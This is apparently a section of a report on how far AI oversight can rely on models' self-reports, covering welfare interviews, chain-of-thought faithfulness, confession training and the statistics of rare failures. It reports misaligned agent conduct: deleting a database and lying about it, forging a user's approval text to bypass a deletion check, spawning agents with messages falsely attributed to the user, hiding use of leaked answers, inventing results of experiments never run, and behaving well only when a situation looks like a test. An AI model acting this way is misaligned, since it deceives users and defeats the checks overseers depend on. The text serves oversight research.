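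## Oversight that relies on what models say about themselves

Developers already use models' statements about themselves when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic describes how it does this in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to explain how it tested them and what it found.

### Interviews before release

Anthropic interviewed copies of Claude Opus 4.6 about their welfare, preferences and moral status before releasing the model in February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). By September it was running such interviews automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers about 1,000 interviews in which Claude Opus 4.7 questioned Mythos 5.1. The 41 starting questions covered topics such as consciousness and the retirement of old models.

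Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about possibly unpleasant parts of its situation on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Its average rating was 4.41, and its answers changed little from one interview to another. Even when Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, the average ratings from the two groups of interviews differed by only 0.69 points.

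This consistency shows that the model has a stable answer, but an answer memorized in training would be just as stable. Mythos 5.1 said in 93.9% of responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% that its introspective abilities were too weak for its reports to be reliable. These statements are self-reports too, so the same doubts apply to them. Anthropic doesn't think the statements come from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the model may have picked them up from discussions of the subject in its training data.

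A model's description of its own conduct is easier to check than a rating of feelings, which nobody can check against behavior. Anthropic runs an automated audit in which one model tests another in about 2,100 simulated scenarios and a judge model scores what happens. One score measures how well the tested model's descriptions of itself match what it does, especially on ethical questions. A good score is some evidence of accurate self-description, but it doesn't show that the model could have predicted its behavior, because in a single conversation it can describe what it has just done or act to match what it has just said.

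### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic also reads the reasoning that models write before they act. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it had no viable dedicated test of whether this reasoning was faithful. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* nevertheless concludes that the reasoning was probably faithful enough to be useful for safety. Anthropic had reviewed a significant part of the data from late in training and a smaller set of audit transcripts, and had found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next.

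Such a review can catch a model that writes one plan and carries out another. It would probably miss the loan decisions described at the beginning, where Claude's remarks about debt fitted both the approval and the rejection. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* is more cautious and warns that the reasoning shown to users has "an uncertain degree of accuracy".

By September 2026 Anthropic was giving each model a score for "unfaithful thinking", meaning thinking that would surprise someone who had read only the model's replies. The score is based on comparing the thinking with the replies, not with the causes of the behavior, so a model that gives the same false reason in both would do well.

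In another test, closer to the planted-cue experiments, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, but here the testers knew where the answer had come from, so they could judge whether the model's final message disclosed the source.

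*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's methods on two grounds that also apply to the later card. Reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and the evaluator models come mostly from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its assumptions. In the September audit, Claude Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge. Anthropic tested for one kind of favoritism and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

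Anthropic also tries not to make the reasoning less informative. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. If developers rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, a model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Any self-report that affects a model's reward creates a similar incentive, even if the model has no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever reports are rewarded.

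### False reports from working agents

The Economic Times reported in 2025 that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites the incident as a reason not to rely on questioning alone. "Lied" implies that the agent had the correct information and misreported it, but a false denial can also be confabulation, and we can't tell from the denial itself which it was.

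Anthropic found comparable cases when it monitored internal use of Fable 5.1. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent got past the check by quoting the user as having written, among other things, "Bypass limit for deletes please". The user had sent an approval message but had never written those words.

In another case, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. Fable 5.1 started a second agent to do the job, but that agent refused to act without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and gave it a message written as if by the user, falsely stating that the user had personally written the review. A safeguard blocked the command. Fable 5.1 had written in its reasoning that an instruction placed at the start of a new session might pass for the user's own, so in this case reading the reasoning did reveal why it did this.

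Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It also used a classifier to look for training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared by several models, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases. The classifier can also miss reports that mislead without contradicting what the model did, such as those that don't mention the use of a leaked answer.

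An agent's claim about what it did is a report of a past event, not a self-prediction or a self-explanation. An overseer with a complete log can check it without knowing the agent's reasons. The difficulty is mostly practical, since people use agents partly to avoid reading long logs.

### Training models to admit misconduct

Some researchers are trying to make models more willing to admit what they have done. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared twice. In one version the model answered correctly and, when the user asked whether the answer was true, said yes. In the other it gave a false answer and then admitted it was false. The training therefore also taught the model to make mistakes on purpose, so that there would be false answers to admit.

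The researchers then tested whether this honesty carried over to more serious matters. They gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns, such as organizing travel, together with a secret objective that it had to hide. One was to book only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of admissions that were true, with recall (R), the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to:

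F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and confessed to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, this did not change when the researchers gave the trained model an innocent cover story to use instead.

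This is a large effect from a small amount of unrelated training. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by reading them. As Li and colleagues point out, the training leads the model to reveal what it was told to do, whether or not it did so. In some tasks, the model had achieved the hidden objective less than half the time. The experiment doesn't show that the model would report a goal it acquired in training and that no text described.

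The trained model was more honest when questioned, but it pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. Its answers also depended on how the researchers questioned it. It admitted less when they asked whether it had done harm, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, and it was more likely to deny everything when they began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

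### Which uses need a prediction and which need an explanation

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what an overseer wants to know.

| Purpose | What the overseer needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to hand a task to a person | The chance that the model will fail | Compare forecasts with results |
| Decide where to test more | The situations where failure is most likely | Run the model in those situations |
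| Find out what an agent did | An accurate report of past actions | Read the log |
| Find the cause of a failure | The cause | Change the suspected cause and run the model again |
| Judge whether good conduct had a bad motive | The cause of behavior that looks fine | Change the situation or the model's internal states |

To decide whether to hand a task to a person, a model only has to predict its chance of failing, not explain why it would fail. If a failure would cost $1,000 and a person's time costs $50, the model should hand over any task where its chance of failing is above 5%. Its forecasts must be calibrated and must differ between easy and hard tasks. A model that estimates a 2% risk when the real risk is 10% will keep tasks it should hand over, and the overconfidence described earlier makes this likely.

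Deciding where to test more is less demanding, since the model only has to rank situations. A forecast that is too optimistic everywhere can still help testers choose the right places. For example, a model greatly overestimated its chances on the mathematical conjectures but ranked them fairly well.

A developer needs to know the cause of a fault to repair it. If a lending model rejects good applicants because of their postcodes but gives income as its reason, the developer may change how the model treats income and leave the fault in place. She at least knows from the failure that there is something to explain.

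A model may behave well in a test partly because it recognizes the test, even if it doesn't say so. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant and could delete files that would incriminate it. It refused, giving reasons such as honesty, and didn't mention that the situation might be a test. Anthropic then suppressed a direction in the model's hidden states that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, and the model deleted the files. Across 100 such scenarios, the unaltered model never misbehaved, but suppressing some directions of this kind raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing random directions had no such effect.

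The model's stated reasons may have been real, but they were probably incomplete. The evidence is not conclusive, because the intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning, and the intervention produced no misconduct in a different test, about financial crimes. Still, an overseer can't use the model's good conduct in the test, or the reasons it gave there, to predict how it will act when it believes nobody is testing it.

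### From accurate predictions to trustworthy reasons

We have to make several assumptions to infer from a model's accurate predictions of its own behavior that it knows itself, and therefore that the reasons it gives also deserve trust.

Oversight that relies on models' predictions of their own behavior assumes that those predictions are good in the situations that matter. After training, models predict their own short answers fairly well, but Blandfort and Pawar found only weak correlations between models' predictions of their general tendencies and their actual behavior. Accuracy in tests also may not carry over to real use if a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

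It assumes that a good prediction draws on information about what causes the behavior. But self-simulation can predict every decision without identifying a cause, as it did for the lending model that decides by postcode.

Even if the model has information about the causes, the argument assumes that it uses this information to explain itself. Direct evidence is limited, but when Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues trained their models, the models' predictions improved more clearly than their accounts of what had influenced their answers.

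Finally, the argument depends on the model saying what it knows. The original GPT-4.1 denied having objectives that were written in its instructions. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed instructions to assert that the moon landing was faked, even though it recognized in its reasoning that this was false and judged the request to be "low-harm". An accurate forecast of its next answer wouldn't reveal that it was willing to say false things.

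A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A tester can compare the model's stated reason with its predictions about edited inputs, as in the postcode example. If the predictions agree with the reason and prove correct over many edits, the explanation is reasonably well supported for applications of that kind. Correctly predicting ordinary decisions does not support the explanation in this way.

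### The arithmetic of rare failures

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of the predictions themselves. A model that misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and always predicts that it will behave well is 99% accurate, but it foresees none of its failures. A second model that misbehaves just as often, but warns before 400 tasks, including 70 of the 100 in which it misbehaves, is only 96.4% accurate.

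| | Always predicts good conduct | Warns about 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 9,900 (99%) | 9,640 (96.4%) |
| Failures foreseen | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 330 |

The model that gives warnings is less accurate but much more useful. A person who reviews the 400 tasks it flags will see 70 failures, while a random 400 would contain about four. Measuring calibration doesn't solve the problem either, since a model that estimates a 1% risk for every task would be well calibrated here.

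Serious misconduct may be much rarer than this. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, the constant prediction of good conduct is 99.99% accurate. The chance that a test of n tasks will contain no failure at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 37% for 10,000 tasks and 5% for 30,000. Testers would need about a million tasks to collect 100 failures, and they would need a sample of roughly that size to measure well what share of the failures the model foresees. In practice they have to look for situations where failures are more common, and the results may not apply elsewhere. One partner that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic saw it read files outside its permitted environment in only one of thousands of trials.

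The same arithmetic applies to confessions. Suppose a model always confesses when it has a hidden objective and falsely confesses 1% of the time when it has none. In a test with equal numbers of both cases, 99% of its confessions are true and its F1 score is 0.995. Now suppose that only 10 of 10,000 conversations involve a hidden objective. The model makes 10 true confessions and about 100 false ones, so only one confession in 11 is true. Its F1 score falls to 0.17, although the model hasn't changed. An overseer who treated each confession as proof would usually be wrong, but the confessions could still be useful for narrowing 10,000 conversations to about 110 that need investigating.

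### The case for using self-reports anyway

Self-reports take few resources to collect, and anyone can ask for one. Belinda Li argues that ordinary users can't use most interpretability tools but could instead ask follow-up questions in the same conversation. For example, a doctor could ask a model whether her suggestion had influenced its diagnosis. A model can also answer questions about situations that would be expensive or dangerous to stage.

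On average, a model's explanations help observers predict its behavior, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a substantial minority are highly misleading. An admission is often more useful than a denial because it gives the overseer something specific to check. A denial is weak evidence unless the overseer knows how often the model denies things that are true.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate instead of as accounts of how the model reached its decision. A medical model could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. She can check the symptoms against the patient's record, and a sound argument is useful whether or not it describes what happened in the network. Such arguments help people judge whether a diagnosis is right, but not whether the model treats certain patients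 differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations are not enough on their own when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human supervision.

### Checks that make self-reports more useful

An overseer can check a model's self-predictions by sealing them. Before the model starts a task, she asks a separate copy what the model will do and how likely it is to break a rule. She stores the answer and a fixed scoring method where neither the working model nor the people who judge the result can see them. This way, the model can't adjust its behavior to fit the prediction, and the judges can't interpret an unclear result to match it. After enough tasks, she has a record of how often the model's warnings were right and how many failures it missed.

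The record is valid only for the version of the model that produced it. Further training can change the model's behavior, so the overseer would have to score new predictions after each update. Li raises the same problem for training models to explain themselves.

She should also compare the predictions with observer baselines, such as a rule that always predicts the average failure rate and a different model given the same information. An outside model may also have less incentive to give a favorable report. Ideally it comes from a different developer, since models from the same family may make the same mistakes. If she can easily run the original model in similar situations, its behavior there is another baseline.

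The strongest checks on explanations compare a report with evidence from inside the network. Anthropic uses a tool that turns a model's hidden states into short English descriptions. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". The model had no means of running code, which was enough to show that the report was false. The tool described the hidden states as the model wrote this report as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is some evidence that the model represented the report as false while writing it, which would make the report more like a lie than confabulation.

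Anthropic also found cases where a model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the tool's output suggested the model had already decided to. Such reasoning would not explain the decision, even if it looked sensible. But the tool's descriptions are also text generated by a trained network, and they can be wrong. Anthropic mostly applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often models decide before they reason. Attribution similarity doesn't rely on generated text, but it can't yet verify an individual explanation.
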